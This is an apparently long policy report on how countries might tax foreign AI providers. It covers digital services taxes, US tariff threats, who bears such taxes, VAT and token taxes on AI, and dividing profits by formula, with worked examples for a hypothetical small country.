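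The design costs the companies money, because a treaty that doesn't cover the DST doesn't oblige the home country to credit it. Suppose Country S charges the provider 30 million and the home country taxes profit at 20%. If the home country lets the provider deduct the DST as a business cost, the provider saves 6 million in tax there and is 24 million worse off overall. A full credit would save it the whole 30 million.

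### Which AI products the taxes cover

Türkiye's DST is broader than Britain's. It covers online advertising, online intermediation, transfers of user data, streaming and certain cloud-computing services. Its rate is 5%, falling to 2.5% in January 2027. The table shows how the two laws would probably treat five ways of earning money from AI.

| Source of revenue | Britain | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|
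| Chatbot subscription | Probably not taxed | Possibly taxed as a cloud service |
| Metered access to a model | Not taxed | Possibly taxed as a cloud service |
| Advertising in a chatbot | Taxed only if linked to a search engine or another covered service | Taxed |
| Advertising beside AI answers in a search engine | Taxed | Taxed |
| Commission on an AI agent's purchases | Taxed only if the service counts as a marketplace | Probably taxed |

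Under the British law, *Digital services tax* (2020), a social media service must have interaction between users as one of its main purposes, whereas a chatbot's customers interact mainly with the model. The law doesn't define a search engine, so *DST16200*, a page of HMRC's internal manual, uses the ordinary meaning of a service whose core purpose is to let people search for webpages or information across the internet. A chatbot that also drafts letters and writes software probably has a wider purpose. An AI service that people use mainly to search the web could count as a search engine, even if it replies in paragraphs instead of links.

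A chatbot company might also argue that another company provides its search function. When a website shows results from another company's search technology, HMRC's *DST16600* would typically treat that company as the search provider. Owning a search engine doesn't automatically make Google's chatbot subscriptions subject to the tax, because HMRC's *DST12200* tests each of a group's online services separately.

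Metered access to AI doesn't fit any of the three categories in the British tax. In Türkiye, whether the tax applies depends on which cloud services the law includes. Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *No Need to Reboot* that companies sell access to generative AI in fundamentally the same way as other cloud services. That would support taxing AI wherever a DST covers comparable cloud products.

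It is less clear whether Britain's DST applies to advertising in a chatbot. The UK government said when it announced the DST that the tax was not a general one on online advertising. A company owes it on an advertising service only if the service benefits significantly from its association with a search engine, social media service or marketplace. A company with only a chatbot might therefore sell advertisements without owing DST, while Google might owe it on similar advertisements if its search business helped sell them.

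AI answers at the top of a search page are part of the search engine, so the advertising revenue remains taxable. But Britain could lose revenue if people took their questions to chatbots instead. The share of British users who used search engines did not fall between 2019 (93%) and 2024 (94%), although people may have been searching less often.

When an AI agent shops for someone, whether digital services tax (DST) is due depends on where it buys. If it orders shoes from a shop's own website, there is no marketplace to tax. If it orders from an independent seller on Amazon, Amazon owes DST on its fee, as it would if a person had placed the order. The AI company might owe the tax if it let sellers offer goods through its chatbot and took a commission. HMRC's *DST18100* describes a marketplace as connecting users who want something with others willing to provide it. But the law also requires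 that one of the service's main purposes be to help users sell things, which may not be true of a general assistant.

Even a very large AI company could fall below the British thresholds, because they count only revenue from the three covered activities. Anthropic's revenue from subscriptions and metered access, for example, would not count towards the £500 million.

Nepal's DST would cover all five kinds of revenue because it charges foreign suppliers 2% on all digital services once their sales in Nepal pass about €12,000 a year. In a September 2026 letter to the prime minister, British campaigners asked the government to extend the UK's DST to AI companies. Tax Justice UK published the letter in *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026).

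Hebous and colleagues warn that a broad DST is hard to define and more likely to tax the same work twice, because businesses can't reclaim it as they can VAT. Suppose a large application company in Country S pays 70 for access to a model and sells its product for 100. A 3% DST on both sales comes to 5.1. A foreign competitor that buys its model access abroad and sells the same product in Country S owes only 3.

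### What the taxes raise

The next table shows what a 3% DST would raise in Country S, in millions a year.

| Revenue covered | Taxable amount | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising and marketplaces only | 0 | 0 |
| Household AI subscriptions | 300 | 9 |
| All AI sales | 1,000 | 30 |

The broadest version raises as much as Kenya's 3% charge would. It replaces about a tenth of the 290 million that Country S loses in wage and company taxes if nobody finds a new job. The narrow version would start to raise money if the provider offered households a free chatbot with advertisements. If local advertisers spent 100 million on these advertisements, the tax would raise 3 million.

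Existing DSTs also raise little money, less than 0.1% of total tax revenue in most countries that have one. But Britain's receipts grew from £380 million in 2021–22 to £808 million in 2024–25. The official forecast for 2030–31 is £1.4 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025). CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026), from an American technology industry group, estimates that Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria together collected about $3.6 billion in 2025.

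### The dispute with the United States

The Tax Foundation reports that the European Commission proposed an EU-wide 3% DST in March 2018. Member states couldn't agree on it, and France went ahead alone in 2019. Austria, Italy, Türkiye and Britain introduced their own taxes in 2020, and Spain followed in 2021. Several governments called their taxes temporary because they expected an international agreement to give market countries a share of large companies' profits.

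Under President Biden, the United States planned tariffs in 2021 against Britain and five other countries with digital services taxes, but suspended them during international tax talks. The plan to give countries more rights to tax companies that sell to customers there later stalled, partly because of American opposition, so governments kept their digital services taxes. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs again.

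India was already withdrawing its digital taxes. In 2016 it had introduced a levy on online advertising, which local businesses withheld from their payments to foreign companies. In 2020 it added a 2% levy on foreign companies' digital sales, which those companies paid themselves. For online marketplaces, this levy applied to the full price of the goods. On a sale of 100 with a commission of 15, India would take 2, while a British-style tax on the commission would take 0.3. India abolished the 2020 levy from August 1, 2024, and the 2016 levy from April 1, 2025.

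Canada halted its 3% digital services tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, to restart trade talks that Trump had broken off. Britain kept its tax in the trade deal it announced with the United States that May.

The United States has also written restrictions into trade agreements. By May 2026, Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan had promised not to impose DSTs that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". Because the promise covers discrimination "in fact", a tax on AI that treats every nationality alike might still break it if nearly all the companies large enough to pay were American.

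In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, which made his ability to impose tariffs quickly less certain. He replaced them with a 10% tariff on imports from all countries, under a law that limits such tariffs to 150 days. Other trade laws still allow tariffs after an investigation.

On June 26, 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a DST on American companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). He said the tariff would override existing trade deals and take effect immediately "if they proceed". Those words seemed aimed at European countries planning new taxes, but the administration also pressed Britain, whose tax was six years old, and warned in August that the threat was "not a bluff". Britain then signalled that it might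 reconsider its tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026), but still had it in late September, when the campaigners wrote their letter.

### The EU's proposed 3% tax

The European Union returned to the idea of a digital services tax (DST) despite the threat of US retaliation. On November 21, 2026, António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' meetings, included a 3% DST in his proposal for the 2028–2034 budget. Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*, describes a tax on online advertising, digital marketplaces and sales of user data. It would apply to companies with worldwide turnover above €750 million and EU digital revenue above €50 million.

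The Commission expects the tax to raise about €5.9 billion a year for the EU budget instead of national treasuries. Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually* (2026) had reported a much higher estimate in September, but raising that much would probably require a broader tax or a higher rate. Countries could keep their own DSTs, so an advertisement shown in France could be taxed at 3% twice, once by France and once by the EU.

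Costa's list does not include AI subscriptions or metered access. An AI company would owe the tax if it sold advertising or ran a marketplace in the EU. The tax on user data might also apply to a website that sold its users' posts to an AI developer for training, though the website would pay it.

After EU leaders discussed the budget on November 26, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the proposed digital tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, promised to oppose it (Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026)). EU tax laws generally require every member state's agreement, so Ireland alone could block it. On December 4 the tax was still a draft, and governments aimed to negotiate the detailed law in 2027, according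 to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034*.

### Whether DSTs discriminate

CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, argues that digital services taxes (DSTs) fall overwhelmingly on American companies because of the revenue thresholds and types of service that governments choose. Some British tax specialists partly agree. Dan Neidle, a tax lawyer, objects that Britain's DST behaves like a tariff, because it taxes a sector in which Britain isn't very competitive and spares others in which it is, such as pharmaceuticals and computer games.

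Supporters reply that a DST, unlike a tariff, applies to domestic companies too. *Donald Trump claims the UK’s Digital Services Tax overwhelmingly targets US tech* (2025), by the British research group TaxWatch, gives the example of Auto Trader, a British online car marketplace that is now large enough to be covered. HMRC data obtained by TaxWatch show that 19 of the 51 groups covered by the tax had headquarters outside the United States, as did 7 of the 25 that paid in 2023–24.

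Bloomberg Tax's *UK Digital Services Tax Mainly Hits US Companies, Data Shows* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures because most of the groups are American. The data don't show how much each group paid. TaxWatch acknowledges that American groups may pay most of the tax, but argues that this would only reflect their larger revenues.

The supporters' reply is weaker for Nepal's tax, which applies only to foreign suppliers. It would also be weak for a tax on AI in Country S. The law could treat local and foreign companies alike, but only foreign ones would pay, because Country S has no AI company of its own. If Mistral's revenue passed the threshold, France could point to it as a local model developer that also pays.

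### What a tariff would cost a small exporter

Suppose Country S introduces the 3% tax on all AI sales and the United States responds with a 100% tariff on Country S's goods. Exporters would have to cut their prices, find other buyers or close down. If this costs Country S 20% of the value of its exports to the United States, the result depends on how much it exports there. The amounts are in millions a year.

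| Exports of goods to the United States | Loss from the tariff | DST revenue | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| 150 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 500 | 100 | 30 | −70 |
| 1,500 | 300 | 30 | −270 |

The United States might not carry out its threat. With exports of 500 million, the tax would be worthwhile on average only if the chance of a tariff were below 30%. Even that limit is optimistic, because it counts the whole 30 million as a gain to the country. If the provider raised its prices, local customers would pay part of the tax.

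Country S could repeal the tax to end the tariff, so the loss might not last long, but American buyers who had found other suppliers might not come back. The exporters would have good reason to oppose the tax, because they would lose sales while the government might spend the revenue on other people, such as displaced office workers.

A DST limited to advertising and marketplaces could provoke the same tariff while raising nothing from AI. The EU is in a stronger position than Country S because it can threaten tariffs of its own on a large volume of American exports, while Country S buys too little for such a threat to matter. A small country that mainly exports services, such as call-centre work, has less to fear from the threatened US tariff because it covers only goods.

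A different tax on foreign providers may not remove the risk of retaliation. CCIA also objects to laws that treat a large volume of local sales as a taxable presence. A fixed charge on every AI subscription, whoever sells it, might meet less resistance. Hebous and colleagues note that the international talks on replacing DSTs treated such charges as a separate kind of tax. If Country S had a million household subscriptions, a charge of 9 a year on each would raise 9 million, the same as a 3% tax on household AI spending. The charge would take a larger share of the price of cheap subscriptions than of expensive ones. The United States could still object if nearly all the sellers were American.

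## Who bears a tax on AI sales, and the case for VAT

A tax on a foreign AI provider's sales brings money into a country only if the provider pays it out of its own profit. If the provider raises its prices by the full amount of the tax, local customers pay it, and their government could have taxed them directly. The share of a tax that reaches buyers as higher prices, called pass-through, depends on what each extra sale costs the provider and how much competition it faces.

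### How a single seller sets its price

Suppose one company sells AI services in a country, and buyers want less as the price rises:

P = a − bQ

Here P is the price, Q is the quantity sold, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is how far the price must fall to sell one more unit. Each unit costs the company c, and the government takes a share t of the revenue. The company's profit is:

Profit = (1 − t)PQ − cQ

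One more unit adds (1 − t)(a − 2bQ) to revenue after tax and c to costs. The company sells more until these two amounts are equal, which gives:

Q = (a − c/(1 − t)) / 2b

P = (a + c/(1 − t)) / 2

If c is zero, the price is a/2 at any tax rate. The company keeps a fixed share of its revenue, so the same price maximizes its revenue before and after tax. The company's owners then bear the whole tax.

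If a is 10 and c is 2, the price is 6 without a tax and 6.11 with a 10% tax. The tax is 0.61 per unit, of which buyers pay 0.11 and the company pays 0.50. The table compares this with other cases.

| Sellers | Unit cost | Price without tax | Price with 10% tax | Tax per unit | Buyers' share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| One | 2 | 6.00 | 6.11 | 0.61 | 18% |
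| One | 6 | 8.00 | 8.33 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Many competitors | 2 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 0.22 | 100% |

These shares also depend on the shape of the demand curve. Suppose that a 1% higher price always reduces purchases by about 1.5%. A single seller with a unit cost of 2 would again charge 6 without the tax, but would charge 6.67 with it. Buyers would pay the entire tax, since the company would still receive 6 per unit. The company would also lose profit, because it would sell about 15% less.

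### Why AI differs from advertising

The main argument that American technology companies bear digital services taxes (DSTs) assumes that serving another customer costs them nothing. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* gives a hypothetical example in which Facebook earns $3 billion from British advertisers and can show another advertisement at no cost. A 2% tax takes $60 million, but the same price maximises Facebook's profit before and after the tax, so Facebook has no reason to raise it. EconoFact acknowledges that this is a simplification, since Facebook spends money on running its platform and adapting it to each country.

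The simplification is less accurate for AI, because a model uses compute for every answer. In Country S, the provider spends 320 million on running the model and has sales of 1,000 million, which is close to the example's ratio of 2 to 6. With the same straight-line demand, a 3% DST would raise prices by about 0.5%, and buyers would pay roughly 5 million of the 30 million the tax raises. Training costs don't affect this result, because the provider pays them however much Country S buys.

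A shortage of chips could make pass-through much higher. If the provider can sell all its chip time in other countries for 6 a unit, it has no reason to accept less in Country S. It would charge 6.67 there to keep 6 after a 10% tax, so local buyers would bear the whole tax. Foreign investors likewise demand a higher return before tax from a small country because they can invest elsewhere.

A free chatbot with advertisements serves both users and advertisers, so a tax on revenue from one group can change what the other pays. Kind and Schjelderup (2024) note in *Taxation and Multi-Sided Platform Industries* that a tax on advertising revenue might lead a platform to start charging its users. A DST that covers advertising but not subscriptions could therefore encourage an AI company to offer fewer free features and sell more subscriptions.

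### How competition changes the result

In the last row of the table, competition has already pushed the price down to the cost of supplying the service. Sellers have no rent to absorb the tax, so they all raise their prices. This could happen with open-weight models if many companies host them and all owe the tax. In that case, Country S couldn't use a sales tax to take money from foreign owners.

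Who bears the tax depends partly on whether a provider's competitors also owe it. Most DSTs exempt companies with revenue below a threshold. If an exempt company offers an equally good model, a large provider that raises its price may lose customers, so it may have to absorb the tax. A high threshold can therefore protect buyers from price increases.

### Evidence from existing digital taxes

No study has measured who bears a DST on AI subscriptions. The existing evidence comes mostly from advertising and online shopping, and it suggests that customers often pay a large part of the tax.

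Hebous and colleagues used data on trade between pairs of countries from 2005 to 2023 to compare imports of digital services with imports of other services, in countries that introduced DSTs and countries that didn't. This accounts for changes that affect all of a country's service imports and for worldwide growth in digital trade. After a DST began, digital imports fell relative to imports of other services, as would happen if the tax had made digital services more expensive.

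The comparison doesn't show how much prices rose or who paid. The researchers counted computer services as digital, including many that DSTs don't tax. Recorded imports could also fall if companies started booking the same sales through local subsidiaries. The data end too early to include much spending on AI.

The consultancy Deloitte Taj forecast that consumers would bear 55% of the burden of France's digital tax, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies only about 5%. It made this widely quoted forecast for the industry group CCIA before the tax began (Bloomberg Tax's *French Digital Tax Will Be Borne by Consumers, Tax Advisers Say* (2019)). A prediction by an interested party is weaker evidence than prices observed after a tax began.

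Published surcharges are more direct evidence. Google adds 5% to the cost of advertisements shown in Austria and 2% in Britain, matching the tax rates there. In France it adds 2%, although the tax is 3%. Its surcharge in Spain was also 2% until July 2024, when it rose to 3%, the full tax rate. Amazon announced a 2% increase in many of its fees for British sellers after Britain introduced its tax, according to the Tax Foundation.

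Meta had absorbed these taxes for years, but in March 2026 it told advertisers that it would charge them "location fees" from July 1 (Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe’s Digital Taxes* (2026)). The fees range from 2% in Britain to 5% in Austria and Türkiye, according to Tuoi Tre News. Meta's change shows that a company's first response to a tax may not last. EconoFact warns that companies can set early prices for political reasons. A company might absorb a tax to win local goodwill, or add a visible surcharge to turn voters against the tax.

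Customers don't necessarily bear the whole of a tax that appears as a surcharge on their bill. Advertisers who know that Google will add 2% may bid less for each advertisement. An AI provider could add a similar surcharge, but who bore the tax would depend on whether the provider also changed its basic price.

The most detailed study is of Amazon. Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026), in *Navigating the Amazon*, find that in most countries Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax, and that sellers largely passed the increase on to consumers. Langenmayr and Muddasani's 2025 draft describes how they tested this. They looked at what Amazon charged independent sellers for storing, packing and delivering goods in France, Italy, Spain and Britain, which introduced DSTs, and in Germany, which did not. Fees rose by at least the full amount of the tax in France, Spain and Britain but hardly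 at all in Italy. (The draft put the average increase at only about half the tax, using a different statistical method.)

To measure the effect on shoppers, they compared independent sellers' prices on Amazon with Amazon's own prices for the same products. DSTs apply to the fees Amazon charges independent sellers, but not to goods Amazon sells itself. After the taxes began, prices from independent sellers who used Amazon's delivery service rose by 0.8% to 2.6%, depending on the country, relative to Amazon's own. Books provided a check, because French and Spanish laws restrict discounts on new ones. Book prices there didn't respond to the tax, while prices of other products did. In Britain, where sellers can price books freely, both rose.

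The increases are surprisingly large, because the tax applies to Amazon's fees and not to the retail price. If the fees were a third of the price, a 3% tax on them would be only 1% of the price. According to the Cato Institute, the study found that consumers in France, Spain and Britain bore between 1.50 and 2.50 euros or pounds for each euro or pound the tax raised. The 2025 draft suggests that rounding, changes in Amazon's other fees and sellers' pricing strategies may explain the excess.

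Amazon's delivery service resembles AI in that each parcel costs money to handle, as each answer costs money to produce. Amazon's independent sellers resemble application companies that buy access to a model and resell it, but leaving Amazon may be harder for a seller than changing models is for an application company. The study therefore makes substantial pass-through plausible for AI but doesn't provide a figure for Country S.

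### How VAT works on imported AI

To charge VAT on imported AI, a country needs a rule about where the provider supplies its service. Hebous and colleagues note that some VAT laws still use the place where the seller does the work. Under such a law, Country S couldn't tax an answer that a model produced on a computer abroad, even if the customer was in Country S. Most modern laws use the customer's location instead, with exceptions for services tied to a place, such as a hotel room.

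For sales to households, the government requires the foreign provider to register, charge VAT and send the money to the government. More than 60 countries have adopted this method for online services and inexpensive imported goods. It works best if registration is simple and the provider can file online. A government can also make an app store responsible for VAT on the subscriptions it sells.

At Country S's rate of 15%, the 300 million that households spend on AI would raise 45 million in VAT. This assumes that the provider does not change its pre-VAT price and that households buy as much as before. Households with fixed budgets would then have 45 million less for other purchases, which would reduce other VAT receipts by about 6 million if all those purchases were taxable.

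Business customers report the VAT themselves under the reverse charge. A company that buys AI services for 100,000 reports 15,000 of VAT as if it were the seller. On the same return, it normally deducts 15,000 as VAT on its purchases, so it owes no net VAT on the purchase. Across Country S, businesses would report 105 million of VAT on their 700 million of AI purchases and reclaim all of it.

Some organisations, commonly banks, insurers and schools, can't reclaim VAT because the law exempts what they sell. The insurance brokerage that replaced its claims clerks might therefore have to pay 15% VAT on its AI subscription, although it paid none on the clerks' wages. If exempt organisations made a fifth of business purchases in Country S, the VAT on those purchases would add 21 million to the 45 million from households. Without the reverse charge, these organisations would pay VAT to a local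 AI supplier but not to a foreign one, so they would have a reason to buy abroad.

VAT on AI sales may not bring in new revenue, since EU countries, for example, were already collecting it on ChatGPT subscriptions in 2024. Similarly, a 2018 Supreme Court ruling let US states make distant sellers collect sales tax. Research cited by Hebous and colleagues found only modest immediate revenue gains, probably because many large online sellers were already collecting the tax.

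The IMF researchers also estimated that a fully effective VAT on digital services could raise at most about 12% of total tax revenue in advanced economies, 3.4% in emerging economies and 7.7% in low-income countries. But a significant share of this would come from domestic services, not imports. The estimate covers far more than AI, including insurance and finance, and assumes that sellers deliver online everything they could. A country that already taxes some of these services would gain less.

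Customs duties are another possible way to tax digital imports. World Trade Organization members agreed in 1998 not to charge them on electronic transmissions, but the agreement lapsed in March 2026. No country had introduced such a duty by July. According to estimates cited by Hebous and colleagues, duties on digital products that replace physical imports would raise only 0.01% to 0.33% of government revenue. VAT on the same transactions could raise as much or more, and businesses could reclaim it.

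### Korinek and Lockwood's case for consumption taxes

To show why governments may come to depend on consumption taxes, Korinek and Lockwood start with the most that a government could raise from wages:

Maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their hours when a tax lowers their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of output when labour's share is 60% to 18% when labour's share is 20%. The maximum approaches zero as labour's share approaches zero.

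A consumption tax continues to raise money because people who live on profits or savings also buy things. Korinek and Lockwood show that a consumption tax at a constant rate is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. Suppose someone has savings of 100, earns 100 and spends all 200. With a 15% consumption tax, they can buy goods worth 174 before tax, the same as with a 13% tax on both their wages and their savings.

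A tax on income from savings makes saving less worthwhile, but a consumption tax at a constant rate doesn't, because it takes the same percentage whenever people spend. The economist Matthew Weinzierl agrees that governments will probably need to tax consumption more (Weinzierl 2025, *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*). He expects the change to be easier than Korinek and Lockwood fear, since most rich countries already have VAT, and considers support for displaced workers a bigger problem.

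The rates could still be high. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5% to replace all its present taxes. Such a rate would encourage evasion and give people more reason to do things themselves instead of paying for them. If AI companies reinvested nearly all their profits, there would also be less consumption to tax. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the companies' capital directly.

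Their argument applies less well to Country S. In their model, the people who own the capital also live and spend in the country that taxes them. The provider's shareholders mostly spend their profits abroad, so a consumption tax in Country S reaches them only when they visit.

### Where token taxes fit

A token is a word or part of a word that an AI model processes, and providers often charge for metered access by the token. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, have proposed taxing tokens. According to Bloomberg Government, Steyer wanted to charge large AI companies a fraction of a cent for each unit of data they process. A campaign spokesperson said the tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers."

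Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax only the tokens that people use for themselves, while people remain the main consumers, and exempt businesses, as VAT does. A tax on business use would raise production costs, as a broad DST does. This would be an extra consumption tax on AI, which a government could collect through its VAT system.

A fixed charge per token also takes the foreign provider's rent less effectively than a percentage tax. If the charge is k per unit, a single seller's price becomes:

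P = (a + c + k) / 2

Buyers pay half of the per-unit charge even when the unit cost is zero. With a unit cost of 2, a charge of 0.61 per unit would raise the price from 6 to about 6.31. A 10% revenue tax would collect the same amount per unit but raise the price to only 6.11.

Falling prices make a fixed charge per token harder to set. Suppose households in Country S pay 10 per million tokens and spend 300 million in total. A charge of 1 per million tokens, or 10%, raises 30 million. If the price then falls 13-fold in a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, the charge becomes 130% of the price. If households used five times as many tokens, they would owe 150 million in tax on AI services worth only 115 million. In practice, the tax would stop many of them from using that much.

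VAT adjusts automatically. Household spending on AI would fall from 300 million to 115 million, and the VAT on it from 45 million to 17 million. But households could use the 185 million they saved to buy other things. If those purchases were taxable, they would bring in the missing 28 million of VAT.

Tokens are also hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum told Bloomberg Government that a government is "in trouble" if it can't identify what it is taxing. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation would rather extend VAT to digital services it doesn't yet cover. Lockwood was more open to a token tax, which might suit a country without VAT, such as the United States. A country with VAT can tax the same household purchases without counting tokens.

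### The burden on poorer households

The Tax Foundation points out that taxes on spending tend to take a larger share of poorer households' income, because these households usually spend a larger share of it. Suppose one household earns 20,000 and spends it all, while another earns 100,000 and spends 60,000. If everything they buy carries 15% VAT, the first pays about 2,600 in VAT, or 13% of its income, while the second pays about 7,800, or 8%. The richer household will pay more later if it spends its savings in the country.

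Korinek and Lockwood deal with this in their model by giving everyone an equal payment from the revenue. If the two households shared the 10,400 equally, each would receive 5,200, leaving the poorer one 2,600 better off and the richer one 2,600 worse off. This works only if the government pays the money out and doesn't need it to replace lost wage taxes.

Exempting AI subscriptions from VAT would be a poor way to help low-income households. In the single-seller example, removing the tax would lower the customer's price only from 6.15 to 6, while the provider's receipts would rise from 5.35 to 6. Kind and Schjelderup describe how a higher VAT rate can even lead a digital newspaper to lower its price and rely more on advertisers, if an extra reader brings in more advertising revenue than the reader costs to serve. The provider of a chatbot with advertisements could do the same, but only if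 the advertising revenue from each extra user exceeded the cost of the compute.

### How much of the provider's rent VAT can reach

As the pricing example shows, a single seller that has to add VAT may lower its pre-tax price to avoid losing customers, just as it may absorb part of a DST. So the most serious objection for Country S, that VAT falls on its own residents and not on the foreign rent, isn't always true. The table applies the example to Country S, with amounts in millions a year. The rows with full pass-through assume that customers buy as much as before.

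| Tax | Pass-through | Revenue | Paid by customers | Paid by provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% DST on all AI sales | Single-seller example | 29.9 | 5.1 | 24.8 |
| 3% DST on all AI sales | Full | 30.9 | 30.9 | 0 |
| 15% VAT on household sales | Single-seller example | 38.6 | 7.2 | 31.4 |
| 15% VAT on household sales | Full | 45.0 | 45.0 | 0 |

A provider with a large margin and straight-line demand would bear most of either tax. The Amazon evidence suggests that full pass-through to customers is also possible, and a provider with scarce chips might sell elsewhere rather than cut its price. Country S could reasonably budget for 39 million to 45 million from VAT on household subscriptions, but it couldn't count on much of the money coming from abroad.

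VAT also can't tax the rent from most business customers, because they reclaim the tax and have no reason to demand a lower price. If the provider's margin is the same on all its sales, businesses account for 280 million of its 400 million rent. A government could make the tax on business purchases non-refundable, but that would turn it into a broad DST at the VAT rate. Local businesses might pay up to 105 million of it, and the provider's home country would have the same grounds to retaliate.

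## Dividing profits between countries by formula

Governments could tax the rent that VAT misses by adding up a multinational's worldwide profit and dividing it between countries with a formula. If the formula counted sales, Country S could tax part of the profit even though the provider has no office there. But the countries that tax this profit now would have to give up taxing some of it, and the United States has refused.

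### Amount A

The most fully worked-out plan is Amount A, the part of the 2021 international agreement meant for market countries. It divides only a slice of a group's profit and leaves the rest under arm's length pricing. Market countries share a quarter of the profit that exceeds 10% of sales:

Profit assigned to a country = 25% × (worldwide profit − 10% of worldwide sales) × the country's share of worldwide sales

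Suppose the provider has worldwide sales of 100,000 million and earns the same 40% margin everywhere, so its profit (again meaning rent) is 40,000 million. The profit above 10% of sales is 30,000 million, and a quarter of that is 7,500 million. Country S accounts for 1% of sales, so it can tax 75 million and collects 15 million.

A 3% digital services tax (DST) would raise twice as much as Amount A. Country S couldn't collect both, because countries that join Amount A must withdraw their DSTs. In return, the countries that now tax the profit would have to give the provider relief from double taxation.

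A country qualifies for a share if a group sells at least €1 million there, or €250,000 if the country's economy is small. Amount A applies only to groups with worldwide revenue above €20 billion and a margin above 10%, and it leaves out mining, oil and regulated finance. The OECD estimated in 2023 that Amount A would move about $200 billion of profit a year, less than 2% of company profit worldwide. Even a very large group contributes little if its margin is ordinary. For example, if the provider's margin were 12% instead of 40%, Country S could tax 5 million of profit and would collect 1 million in tax.

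Anthropic's revenue is high enough for Amount A, but its operating losses would keep it out. A group joining for the first time must also pass a test based on its margins in earlier years, so Anthropic might stay out for some time after becoming profitable. Amount A would cover Nvidia, and would move about $16.5 billion to market countries based on Nvidia's operating profit for the quarter to October 2026. Amount A counts goods as sold where the final customer receives them, so most of this would probably go to countries with data centres. Country S would get none of it, although its AI subscriptions help pay for the chips.

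Amount A needs a treaty, which the OECD published in draft in October 2023. To take effect, the treaty must be ratified by at least 30 countries that together hold at least 600 of 999 points. The points are allocated according to where the largest corporate groups have their parent companies. The United States has 486 points, so the treaty can't take effect without US ratification, which would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In January 2025 the US government withdrew its support for the whole 2021 agreement.

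### The Windfall Trust's progressive tax

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes to enlarge both parts of the 2021 agreement. Market countries would get 30%, 40% or even 50% of profit above the 10% level, up from 25%, still divided by sales. The global minimum tax would rise from 15% to perhaps 25%. Governments would set their own rates for smaller companies, so the most profitable multinationals would pay higher rates than local businesses. In the proposal's example, a company earning $100 billion might pay 30% or more while a small shop pays 20%.

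At a 50% share, Country S could tax 150 million and would collect 30 million. The higher minimum rate would bring it no extra revenue. The top-up on the hub company in the earlier example would double from 31.5 million to 63 million, but the hub's country or the parent's country would still collect it.

The Windfall Trust estimates that a 25% minimum tax would raise an extra $400 billion a year or more. This rough figure is based on an OECD estimate of $155 billion to $190 billion for the 15% tax, but the OECD's later estimate for the first year was much lower. The Trust also says that giving market countries a larger share of profits wouldn't change the total tax collected, which is true only if tax rates are equal. For example, moving 150 million in profits from a hub that charges 15% to Country S, which charges 20%, raises the total tax on them from 22.5 million to 30 million.

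Higher rates for larger companies would encourage groups to split up, as the Windfall Trust acknowledges. A large profit is not necessarily rent, since a company with enormous data centres needs a large profit just to give its investors a normal return. The Windfall Trust presents the plan as a long-term strategy that might become possible after an economic shock.

### Dividing all profit by sales

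A more radical reform, called formula apportionment, would divide the whole profit between countries by formula. If the formula used only sales, Country S could tax 1% of the 40,000 million profit, or 400 million, and would collect 80 million. That equals its ordinary company tax on all the provider's local rent.

The group's internal prices would no longer matter. In the earlier example, the tax in Country S would be the same whether the local subsidiary paid 920 million or 520 million to use the model, and whether the hub company or the parent owned the model. Tax Justice Network (2025) favours formula apportionment for this reason, especially for lower-income countries. American states already divide companies' profits by formula, and most now use only sales in the formula.

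A sales formula treats every sale as equally profitable, and companies could exploit this. Suppose the provider merged with a supermarket group that had sales of 100,000 million, a profit of 2,000 million and no shops in Country S. The combined group would have a profit of 42,000 million, but Country S would account for only 0.5% of its sales. The tax there would fall from 80 million to 42 million, although nothing had changed in the AI business. Governments could apply the formula to each line of business separately, but they would then have to divide shared costs between the AI and grocery businesses, which would bring back some of the disputes the formula was meant to end.

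### Adding payroll and assets

Countries with engineers and data centres would want the formula to count both. The table divides the same 40,000 million in two ways. The second way gives equal weight to a country's shares of the group's sales, payroll and tangible assets. Legal ownership of the model doesn't count, because a group could move it too easily.

| | Share of sales | Share of payroll | Share of assets | Profit by sales only, millions | Profit by all three, millions |
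|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country S | 1% | 0% | 0% | 400 | 133 |
| Home country | 40% | 80% | 50% | 16,000 | 22,667 |
| Data-centre host | 4% | 5% | 40% | 1,600 | 6,533 |
| Other markets | 55% | 15% | 10% | 22,000 | 10,667 |

Country S loses two-thirds of its share, and its tax falls from 80 million to 27 million. The data-centre host's share roughly quadruples.

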